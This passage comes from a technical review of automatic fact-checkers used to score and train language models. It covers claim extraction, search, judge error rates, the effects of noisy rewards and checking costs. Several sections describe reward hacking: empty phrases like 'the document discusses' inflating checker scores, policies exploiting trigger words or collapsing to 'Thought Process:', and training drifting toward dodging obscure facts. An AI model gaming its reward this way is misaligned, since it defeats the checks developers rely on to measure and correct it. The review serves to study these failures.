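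Three human raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and they preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because the raters were asked which list had the least unverifiable content, but Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance step, which is meant to remove unsuitable claims, to save time and money. The result shows that VeriScore's extraction is better than SAFE's extraction and rewriting, but not that it is better than the whole of SAFE.

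Extraction can change a score even when the answer stays the same, as some of the raters' complaints about SAFE show. From one passage, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House, including that it "is a place". If a checker added "The Norrvik Bridge is a bridge" to the table above as a supported claim, Lindqvist's biography would go from 2 supported claims out of 5 to 3 out of 6, raising its precision from 40% to 50%.

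VeriScore has this problem too. Amatya and colleagues found that it counted bare song titles as supported claims in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two separate supported facts. The extraction is also unstable. When they scored the same answers twice, fewer than half produced identical lists of claims. Differences in wording may not affect the score, but some of the instability seems to. In a separate test with SAFE, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave averages 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale, which is enough noise to hide a small improvement or be mistaken for one.

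### Searching for evidence

VeriScore searches Google for the exact text of each claim and keeps up to ten results. The judge sees each result's title, link and short snippet, but not the page itself. Song and colleagues' human annotators found that the first result helped to settle the claim 35.6% of the time, and the last result only 13.3%. SAFE sends five queries per claim, but *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that many of the results are duplicates and that the extra results may distract the judge.

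Snippets work well for facts that an encyclopedia would state in one sentence. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's explanations and book continuations, half of which were supported. The supported claims closely matched something in a snippet. Nothing in the results directly contradicted the unsupported ones, but usually some part of the claim wasn't mentioned. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868. No result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. An expert with a library might be able to check this, but a judge with ten snippets can't tell whether the model made it up.

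Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web evidence and then against Wikipedia. The untrained Llama model's precision was 35.1% with web evidence and 14.0% with Wikipedia, and the two sources led to the same verdict on about 73% of its claims. Two training methods scored slightly below the untrained model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia.

FActScore defines an answer's precision relative to a chosen source, so neither figure is wrong. But when a developer reports that a model is "35% factual", readers usually take it to mean that 35% of the model's claims are true. The web figure is probably closer to the share that are true, even though web pages contain errors.

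### Judging each claim

Song and colleagues start from three possible verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with any part. Otherwise it is inconclusive, either because the evidence says nothing about some part or because different results disagree. Human annotators applied these labels to 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from models' answers:

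| Verdict | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55 |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8 |
| Inconclusive, no evidence on some part | 128 | 40 |
| Inconclusive, evidence disagrees | 7 | 2.2 |

Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges the last three rows into one "unsupported" label. The evidence contradicted 9 of the 144 claims that would receive this label. A hallucination rate calculated from these labels therefore mostly counts claims that nobody has shown to be false.

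Requiring support for every part of a claim penalizes complex sentences. FActScore's biography claims average 7 words, while claims from GPT-4's answers to "explain like I'm five" questions average 12. Many of these can't be shortened without losing their point. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately, but a snippet is unlikely to contain evidence that one strengthened the other. A model that explains causes will therefore tend to score lower than one that lists dates, even if it makes no more mistakes.

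### Computing the score

FActScore reports precision alone, averaged over the prompts that the model chose to answer. A model can raise its score by refusing the difficult ones or by writing less. SAFE's remedy, which VeriScore adopted, is to combine precision P with the approximate recall R described earlier, the number of supported claims divided by K and capped at 1:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, so it is low if either is low. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each type of prompt, which was 26 for biographies. The answer about Lindqvist has P = 0.4 and R = 2/26, or about 0.08, so its F1@K is 0.13. Song and colleagues concede that F1@K favors long answers, even when a short one would do.

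How a study scores answers with no claims can greatly change the precision it reports. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero. Under this rule, FAITH, the method whose model learned to answer in a word or two, had a precision of 10.1% on general factual instructions. Leaving out the answers without claims would have raised it to 78.1%.

None of these scores depends on whether a claim answers the question. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions for the models that wrote at length. The true effect is probably smaller, because among the claims on which two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the model's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

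### The 300-claim audit

We can estimate how often the verdict itself is wrong from the 300 claims that two members of Amatya's team labelled. The claims came from the answers of six models, the untrained Llama and the five trained versions. The annotators didn't see VeriScore's verdicts. They saw the prompt, the sentence the claim came from, and up to ten search results, and judged the claim from that evidence alone. A claim counted as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it, as it does in VeriScore.

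Both annotators gave a usable label to 261 of the claims, and they agreed on 78% of these, or 203 claims. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as they agreed with each other. It matched their shared verdict on 84% of the 203 claims, but that doesn't make it more reliable than a person, because this comparison leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably the difficult ones.

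The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These rates imply that in about 28 of its 32 errors, VeriScore rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

To see what this could do to a score, suppose that an answer contains 25 claims and VeriScore accepts 10 and rejects 15. The reported precision is 10/25, or 40%. If the audit's rates held for this answer, the number of claims that the evidence really supports would be

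10 × 0.97 + 15 × 0.35 ≈ 15

and the precision would be about 60%. With 20 claims accepted and 5 rejected, the same calculation gives about 85% instead of 80%, so the underestimate is greatest for answers with many rejected claims.

This is an illustration and shouldn't be used to correct real scores. The researchers balanced their sample between accepted and rejected claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones, so it has a larger share of irrelevant claims than ordinary answers do. The rates also come only from claims on which two people agreed, and VeriScore may do worse on the others. The 65% is based on only about 80 rejected claims, so it could easily be off by ten points.

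The audit also can't detect a failed search, because the annotators saw the same kind of evidence as VeriScore. They too would have marked Lindqvist's training in Stockholm as unsupported. The audit's count of wrongly rejected claims therefore leaves out true claims for which the search found no evidence. Some claims that both VeriScore and the annotators accepted may also rest on a mistaken web page.

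Knowing whether the lopsided errors are specific to VeriScore would help show whether a better judge could fix them. Two studies of other checkers suggest that the errors aren't always in the same direction.

### Checkers with equal accuracy and different errors

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested only the judging step. It ran five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. The checkers were OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three models from MiniCheck, a family of small models trained for this task. The usual measure for comparing such checkers is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

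GPT-4-turbo and the best MiniCheck model, which has 7 billion parameters, had nearly the same overall balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often rejected different claims. On 5 of Godbole and Jia's 14 datasets (counting the parts of one dataset separately), both checkers rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

The balance between the two kinds of error also varied. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by specialists, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The MiniCheck model's rates were nearly the reverse. Suppose that half the claims in a model's answers are supported. A checker with GPT-4-turbo's rates would accept 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 47%, or about 58% of the claims. With the rates swapped, it would accept about 43%. The measured precision would differ by 15 points even though the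 two checkers would be equally accurate.

Godbole and Jia found gaps of this kind when the checkers estimated the error rates of real systems. On a set of interview summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated the error rates of all the summarizing models and the other two overestimated them. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of claims that were wrong by up to 12.9 points. It underestimated the share of summaries that were wrong by up to 29.8 points, counting a summary as wrong if it had any unsupported claim. On another dataset the same checker overestimated errors, so a developer can't assume that a checker's bias will have the same direction on new data.

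The bias may also depend on which model wrote the text being checked. On news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overestimated the remaining errors of models with about 7 billion parameters by 7.3 points, but overestimated those of larger models by only 0.8 points. Most factuality experiments train models of the smaller size.

A consistent bias would matter less if the checkers still ranked systems correctly. For each pair of systems, Godbole and Jia tested whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and whether the checker's verdicts did. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong on average and the MiniCheck model 20%. These errors are less serious than the rates suggest, because no checker ever preferred a system that people had found to be significantly worse. The checkers either missed significant differences or found ones that the human labels didn't show.

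Checkers make mistakes partly because they rely on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source. They can easily accept a sentence copied from a document with one number changed. They also wrongly rejected many supported claims that paraphrased the source. This could explain some of VeriScore's wrong rejections, since a model writing from memory may not use the same words as a Google snippet, but nobody has tested this on the claims in the audit.

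A developer with some human labels can reduce the bias. Many checkers output a number between 0 and 1 and accept a claim if it exceeds 0.5. Godbole and Jia used labelled examples from one system to move this threshold until the checker's estimated error rate matched the human one, then applied the new threshold to other systems. On one set of question-answering data, this reduced the average error in the estimate from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead raised it to 20.2 points. The most accurate threshold for judging individual claims is therefore not the best one for measuring a model, so a developer has to decide which of the two the checker is for.

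### Raising a score with empty phrases

If checkers rely on surface features, it should be possible to raise a score without adding any facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried this with six methods for checking a summary against its source. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries that scored in the top fifth on each method. These pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", so they used the sentence fragment "the document discusses" to try to raise the scores.

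When Ramprasad and Wallace added a stock phrase to the end of a summary, its score rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting the summary's factual errors raised the score by about as much, and the difference between summaries by small and large models was often smaller. Four of the six methods scored a stock phrase alone more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summary. In one of the paper's more extreme examples, MiniCheck gave the claim that water has a "structural memory" a score of 0.005, and then 0.49 with "The document discusses" added.

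Harmless rewording also changed scores. MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained checker, often gave a summary a lower score when it said someone "did not realize" a test was on a different day instead of saying they "mistakenly believed" it was on a certain day.

The exception was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to rate consistency with the source. The added phrases hardly affected it, and it reliably preferred corrected summaries to the originals. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, each with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was true but didn't match. It scored the summary that didn't match higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered.

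These tricks probably wouldn't work directly on VeriScore, because its extraction step should find no verifiable claim in "the document discusses". Its judging step is closer to what Ramprasad and Wallace tested. Song and colleagues' original version judges claims with prompted GPT models, which should resist empty phrases better than the small trained model in their cheaper version. Ramprasad and Wallace found that type of small model easier to fool, but they didn't test either version of VeriScore.

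### Newer checkers

Most of the checkers in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones do better. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* introduces BAFE, which sends one search query per claim. On 786 claims from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, more often than SAFE did. The annotators could search the whole internet, so this test, unlike the 300-claim audit, also counts errors caused by the checker's failure to find evidence. But the test covers only biographies, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors are mostly wrong rejections.

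Automatic judges can sometimes be improved without a new model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o correctly picked the more factual of two long answers 63% of the time with one prompt and 78% with another, although the method of reading its choice also differed slightly. Judges that could use tools such as web search agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did. People get tired and run out of time, and earlier work that the paper cites found that they notice fewer errors in text that sounds confident.

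In the judging step, small trained checkers now match much larger general models. On a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, the 8-billion-parameter FaithLens averages 86.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averages 86.1. These are F1 scores averaged over both kinds of verdict, so they aren't directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above. FaithLens was trained partly on explanations written by a larger model. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such explanations by training a checker against an opponent.

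They start with two copies of one small model. One copy, the generator, reads a question and a document and writes an answer that the document doesn't support. The other copy, the detector, tries to catch it. Both learn by GRPO. To score an answer, the trainer runs the detector on it ten times and gives the generator

reward = 0 if the detector never catches the error, otherwise 1 − (share of attempts that catch it)

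The generator gets a reward of 0.8 for an error that the detector catches in two of ten attempts. It gets no reward if the detector never catches the error, because the case may be too hard to learn from or may not be an error at all. Once the generator has improved, the researchers freeze it and train the detector on a mix of its answers and faithful ones before starting the next round.

The generator soon earned high rewards by writing faithful answers, which the detector correctly left unflagged most of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded an answer only if it left out the known correct answer or introduced a name that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began producing empty answers and refusals, so they penalized those too. They read ten answers produced with all of these safeguards and ten produced without the checks that an error was present.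 Nine of the first ten contained a real hallucination, and none of the second ten did.

The main test was RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions of data in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The first two columns of figures below cover only question answering.

| Checker | Hallucinated answers caught (%) | Flagged answers that were hallucinated (%) | F1, average of three tasks |
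|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediate verdict | 88.1 | 32.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 80.0 | 51.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on human labels | 74.4 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
| The same after one round of self-play | 78.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning first, after three rounds | 76.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the last row, where a 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches GPT-4o without learning from a larger model's explanations. It did learn from human labels, which they used to select the reasoning it was first trained on. The best result came from ordinary training on human labels followed by a round of self-play. The training examples also came from RAGTruth, so these checkers had an advantage over GPT-4o on this test.

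GPT-4o's results show the same imbalance as the audit. When asked for an immediate verdict on question answering, it caught most of the hallucinated answers, but two-thirds of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. Reasoning first reduced that share to about half, and training on human labels reduced it to about a quarter.

On LLM-AggreFact, self-play raised the average score of an even smaller checker, with 4 billion parameters, from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. This is still slightly below the scores of FaithLens and GPT-5.2. All of these checkers received the relevant document along with the claim, so none of them had to search for it. Yang and colleagues also repeated the training with a fixed generator. The checker's score rose to 83.3 in the first round, but fell to 73.6 after a second round of training on the same generator's errors.

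## How checking errors become part of what the model learns

Every checker described so far makes mistakes, so training on its verdicts will sometimes reward false claims and penalize true ones. The damage depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the claim is true, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else, such as the claim's subject or wording.

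### Random errors

Suppose that a checker accepts a false claim with probability a and rejects a true one with probability b. Let p be the answer's true precision, the share of its claims that are true. The checker accepts a fraction 1 − b of the true claims and a fraction a of the false ones, so the expected measured precision is

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every answer, the leading a has no effect on GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. The factor (1 − a − b) shrinks the differences between answers but preserves their order as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, all answers have the same expected score, and if it is above 1, less accurate answers have higher expected scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for answers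 that are simply right or wrong.

The formula preserves the order only on average. Take two answers of 20 claims each, one with 13 true claims (a precision of 0.65) and one with 14 (0.70). Let each verdict be wrong 16% of the time, which is how often VeriScore contradicted the annotators' shared verdict in the 300-claim audit. The expected scores are 0.602 and 0.636, so the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.034. Each verdict has a variance of 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is

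√(2 × 0.134 / 20) ≈ 0.12

The noise is more than three times the gap, so if the noise is approximately normal, the worse answer scores higher about 38% of the time.

If each check of an answer made independent errors, averaging 30 checks would cut the chance of putting the answers in the wrong order to about 5%, but it would take 600 verdicts per answer instead of 20. Rerunning one checker on the same search results wouldn't achieve this, because it would repeat most of its mistakes. Training instead averages over many prompts and rollouts. Comparisons like this one push the policy the right way 62% of the time and the wrong way 38%, so it still improves, but more slowly.

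A trainer who knows a and b can undo the shrinkage by subtracting a from the measured precision and dividing by (1 − a − b), which turns 0.602 back into 0.65. But the correction also increases the noise by the same factor, so the worse answer still scores higher 38% of the time. Cai and colleagues point out that with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's normalization would completely cancel such a correction, so they apply theirs after normalization.

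Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do over a whole training run. They treat each rollout as either good or bad and write the rate at which the probability q of a bad one changes as

dq/dt = −η × (J / σ) × q²(1 − q)², with J = 1 − a − b

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the bad rollouts die out or take over, and its size affects only the speed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning did reverse at about J = 0.

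Unlike the factuality recipes, this equation has no KL penalty. Errors shrink the differences between rewards but leave the penalty unchanged. If a recipe only subtracts the group's mean, multiplying the reward differences by 0.68 has the same effect as raising the penalty's weight, β, by 47%, and the policy stays closer to the original model however long it trains. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy when there is a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

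Experiments differ widely on how much random error a policy can tolerate. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of rollouts lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing them for only 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In factuality training, most random errors would affect rollouts individually, which was the more harmful kind in that paper.

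### Systematic errors

Now suppose that the checker rejects 5% of true claims about well-known facts and 40% of true claims about obscure ones, because the search often finds nothing on them. It accepts 5% of false claims. Compare two answers of 20 claims:

| Answer | True, well known | True, obscure | False | True precision | Expected measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.775 |
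| B | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.815 |

Answer B has three false claims but a higher expected reward than answer A, so averaging more checks makes the wrong ranking more likely. A single check ranks B above A about 66% of the time, and the average of 25 independent checks does so about 98% of the time.

The reward therefore trains the policy to avoid obscure facts. Among several rollouts about a minor composer, one that sticks to his nationality and the general history of his period will tend to outscore one that names his teachers. When the checker wrongly rejects a teacher's name, the error rewards the rollouts that leave it out, though it would cancel out if every rollout named the same teacher.

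Other biases would work in the same way. The checkers that Godbole and Jia tested often rejected claims that paraphrased the source, so a policy trained on their verdicts could earn more reward by imitating the wording of typical web pages. VeriScore's bias against causal explanations would reward a policy for listing dates instead of explaining causes.

### Why training finds the errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in 2022 by using one reward model as the standard of true quality and training others to imitate it. When they optimized a policy against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, but the standard's score rose at first and then fell. Early in training, the easiest way to score higher is to write better answers. Later, the answers that the imitation overrates are among the highest scoring, and the policy learns to produce more answers like them.

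Mathematics and code seemed safer because their rewards come from fixed rules. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The table gives the results for several kinds of added error, using Gupta and Joshi's report for the accuracies and the switch to Chinese.

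| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | The policy dropped the mark, then learned normally |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | The policy answered in Chinese |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalled, and nearly every rollout passed by about step 50 |
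| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

Accuracy stopped improving once nearly all the rollouts passed, because their rewards no longer differed. The two trigger words had different effects because a policy that opened with "Certainly" went on to do the sum properly, while one that used "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

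The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The drop in accuracy depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger, multiplied by the average advantage of the rollouts that contained it. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because its advantage was too small. In another comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer caused a plateau, while one that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors but caused a collapse. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, notes that correction formulas like the one above use only error rates, whereas the effect of systematic errors depends on their pattern.

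A policy can learn to exploit a checking error that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an LLM judge tended to approve anything that opened like a line of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But a policy doesn't exploit every flaw. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. The share of reward that went to these programs did not grow, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed, though nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The faulty programs probably shared no simple feature that the policy could learn to produce.

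### Do these results apply to long answers?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. This may make checking errors look less harmful than they are. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems with their original text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

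The formula for expected precision applies to any checker with constant error rates, whatever the subject, but the mild effect of wrong rejections in the arithmetic experiments probably doesn't carry over to factuality. In those experiments, a policy could avoid wrong rejections by writing the same answer in a different format or language, with no loss of accuracy. If a checker rejects a true claim about a composer's teacher because no web page mentions it, rewording the claim won't help, so the easiest way for the policy to raise its reward is to drop it. This matters for VeriScore because its errors in the audit were mostly wrong rejections.

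The pattern in the invented example has a counterpart in mathematics. A checker that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. The same checker rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In the notation above, a was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the stronger one, so any b above 0.17 would have reversed the reward for the stronger model. This was a comparison between models, not a training run, but a policy that improves during training could cause the same shift.

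The closest evidence to factuality in the review comes from medical questions, where a judge decided which rubric items each answer satisfied. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of items and wrongly rejected 6.8%, which gives a J of about 0.83. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, that would be well within the safe range. Yet during training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited items that the answers didn't satisfy rose from 39% to 65%, while training with a strong judge showed no such trend.

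Another experiment in the review suggests that J needs to be well above zero. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. VeriScore's 84% accuracy in the audit falls between these levels. The comparison is rough because of the audit's limits, but it gives no reason to assume that VeriScore is accurate enough.

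### One reward for forty claims

Even a perfect checker leaves another problem, called credit assignment. The reward measures how good the whole answer was, but training has to change the probability of particular words. Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, 30 of them true, and the average precision in its group is 0.60. Its advantage is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. Every token shares that advantage, so the update makes the 10 false claims more probable along with the 30 true ones.

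This evens out over many rollouts, because a false claim lowers the score of any answer it appears in. But with 40 claims it lowers the score by only 1/40, or 0.025. If each of the other 39 claims has a 65% chance of being true, independently of the rest, they alone make precision vary with a standard deviation of about 0.074. For the effect of one claim to reach twice its standard error, a trainer would need about 70 rollouts in which the claim is true and 70 in which it is false:

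| Claims per answer | Verdicts wrong | Rollouts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 7 |
| 40 | 0% | 70 |
| 40 | 16% | 160 |

The number of rollouts needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sample four per prompt. With so few, the model can learn very little about whether one particular fact is true. It can learn habits that recur across thousands of prompts, such as giving exact dates or hedging about obscure people, because their effects add up. This may be part of why factuality training so often changes how long and how cautious a model's answers are.

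An all-or-nothing reward is coarser still, since one false claim costs the other 39 their reward.

### Scoring claims or sentences separately

The obvious remedy is to reward each claim or sentence on its own. FactAlign does this in offline training. It uses an algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. An answer counts as good if its F1@100, the combined score with K set to 100, is above a threshold set at the model's own average. FactAlign then adds a second term for individual sentences:

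loss = answer-level loss + λ × sentence-level loss

where λ sets the weight of the sentence term, and each term has its own KL strength. A good answer can therefore contain sentences that the training discourages.

Amatya and colleagues compared FactAlign's released model with the model it started from and found that F1@100 rose by 2.7 points, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. But when they applied the method to their common 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained model did no better than the untrained one. Neither test separates the effect of the sentence term from that of the answer term, so they don't show whether finer scoring helped.

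Separate scoring also requires tracing each verdict back to the words responsible for it. Claim extraction makes this difficult because it rewrites the text. The claim "The Norrvik Bridge opened in 1933" came from "It opened two years later", and the year depends on a date in the previous sentence. If that date is wrong, the claim about the opening is wrong too, although nothing in its own sentence needs to change. Scoring whole sentences makes the tracing easier, but then the sentence about Lindqvist and her design gets one label even though it contains a true claim and a false one.

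Errors in the verdicts also matter more in claim-level training, where a wrong rejection directly penalizes a true claim. In a score for the whole answer, the same error lowers the reward by only a fraction, and random errors partly cancel. If the audit's rates held, the evidence would support about a third of the claims that VeriScore's verdicts penalized.

Results from scoring individual steps of reasoning in mathematics are also discouraging. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO against a model that scores such steps. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from the wording.

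One way to limit the damage is to use only the verdicts that are usually right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't. The method trains the policy away from rejected answers and doesn't treat accepted ones as correct. The opposite is true of VeriScore, whose acceptances are the more reliable verdicts, with 97% confirmed by the annotators. The equivalent for factuality would therefore be to reward accepted claims and ignore rejected ones. True claims about obscure subjects would then not be penalized directly, but they would still get less reward than well-documented ones, so the policy would still have a reason to avoid them.

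## What checking costs inside the training loop

An accurate checker is of little use in online training if it is too slow. Checking answers for offline preference training can take a week without delaying other work, and later runs can reuse the verdicts. In online training, the trainer can't compute a group's advantages until the checker has scored every answer in it, and each step produces new answers that the old verdicts don't cover.

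The delay from checking matters more than the number of checks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an offline and an online version of their model on about the same 4,000 prompts. The offline version needed about 40,000 checks (ten answers per prompt) and the online version about 16,000 (four per prompt). But a developer can run all 40,000 at once on any free machines, while the 16,000 arrive a few at a time and training has to wait for each batch. Changing the reward in online training also means checking a new set of rollouts. The paper compares five versions of the reward, and offline training could have used the same claim verdicts for all five.

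### Sixty calls for one answer

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, counted what VeriScore does to score an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims:

| Step | Calls | Made for |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 14 | Each sentence |
| Searching Google | 23 | Each claim |
| Judging claims | 23 | Each claim |

The 60 calls took a little over 100 seconds, with 83 seconds spent on model calls and 21 on searches. Part of the delay is unavoidable because searching requires a claim, and judging the claim requires the search results. The original program also makes most of its calls one after another, even when they don't depend on each other.

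Extraction is slow because the model works through the answer sentence by sentence. Song and colleagues trained small models to make VeriScore affordable. On one graphics processor (GPU), these models took about four hours to extract the claims from 400 answers, or 36 seconds per answer. Judging 10,000 claims took about two hours, or 0.7 seconds per claim. With commercial models, scoring 400 answers cost $1,038 in 2024, about $2.60 per answer. That is not far below the estimate of $4 that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite for having a person check an answer.

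The 23 searches for one answer cost less than two cents in total, at the 2025 price used by Rajendhran and colleagues. They used a price of $0.75 per 1,000 queries from Serper, which VeriScore uses to search Google.

### The bill for one training run

The online run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 3,920 prompts with 4 rollouts each, for a total of 15,680 responses to check. Their trained model averaged about 40 claims per answer on the test benchmarks. If the rollouts were similar, the run required over 600,000 claim checks. The totals below are calculated from the cost or time per response and are not reported figures. The times assume that the checker handles one response at a time.

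| Way of checking | One response | 15,680 responses |
|---|---|---|
| People | $4 | About $63,000 |
| VeriScore with commercial models, at 2024 prices | $2.60 | About $41,000 |
| Original VeriScore | 2 minutes | About 22 days |
| The version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built | 5 seconds | About 22 hours |
| Searches alone, 40 per response | $0.03 | About $470 |

The number of claims per answer is the least certain figure. Amatya and colleagues reran this recipe at a smaller scale, and their model wrote about 25 claims per answer. At that rate, the total would fall to about 400,000.

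The waiting time could also be shorter than the table suggests. If the checker scores all four rollouts for a prompt at the same time, and the trainer takes one prompt at a time, training pauses 3,920 times instead of 15,680. The total wait is then about 5.4 days with the original VeriScore and 5.4 hours with the fast version.

Even so, this run is very small compared with training runs for mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored answers, 340 times as many as this run. Checking that many long answers one after another would take about 20 years at 2 minutes each, or about 10 months at 5 seconds each.

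Checking time is also a reason to keep groups of rollouts small. By the earlier estimate, a trainer would need about 140 rollouts to detect the effect of a single claim in a 40-claim answer, even with perfect verdicts. At 5 seconds per response, checking 140 rollouts for each of the 3,920 prompts would take about 32 days.

### From two minutes to five seconds

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under 5 seconds while keeping all of VeriScore's steps. Their program sends all the sentences of an answer to the extraction model together, runs the searches concurrently, and then sends all the claims for judging together. The three stages still run in order, but with enough hardware, each takes only about as long as its slowest call.

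Fact-checking occupied 32 of the 72 GPUs, or 44%. Those 32 were Nvidia H100s running eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to extract and judge the claims. The policy had only 8 billion parameters. Training it took another 32 GPUs, and the remaining 8 generated text during training.

The fast version therefore saves time by using more hardware. Using 32 GPUs for 5 seconds takes 160 GPU-seconds. For their final evaluations, the researchers could run the original VeriScore on a single H100, and if its 2 minutes refer to that setup, it takes only 120 GPU-seconds. The comparison is rough, because the 32 GPUs can work on several answers at once, which lowers the GPU-seconds per answer, and because the fast version uses much larger models. Even when calls are sent together, each answer still needs an extraction call for every sentence, and a search and a verdict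 for every claim.

The checking GPUs also sit idle while the policy writes, and the training GPUs sit idle while the checker works. A trainer can use this idle time by having the policy write the next answers before the scores for the previous ones arrive. Those answers come from a slightly outdated policy, which loses some of the benefit of training online.

### One model call instead of 37

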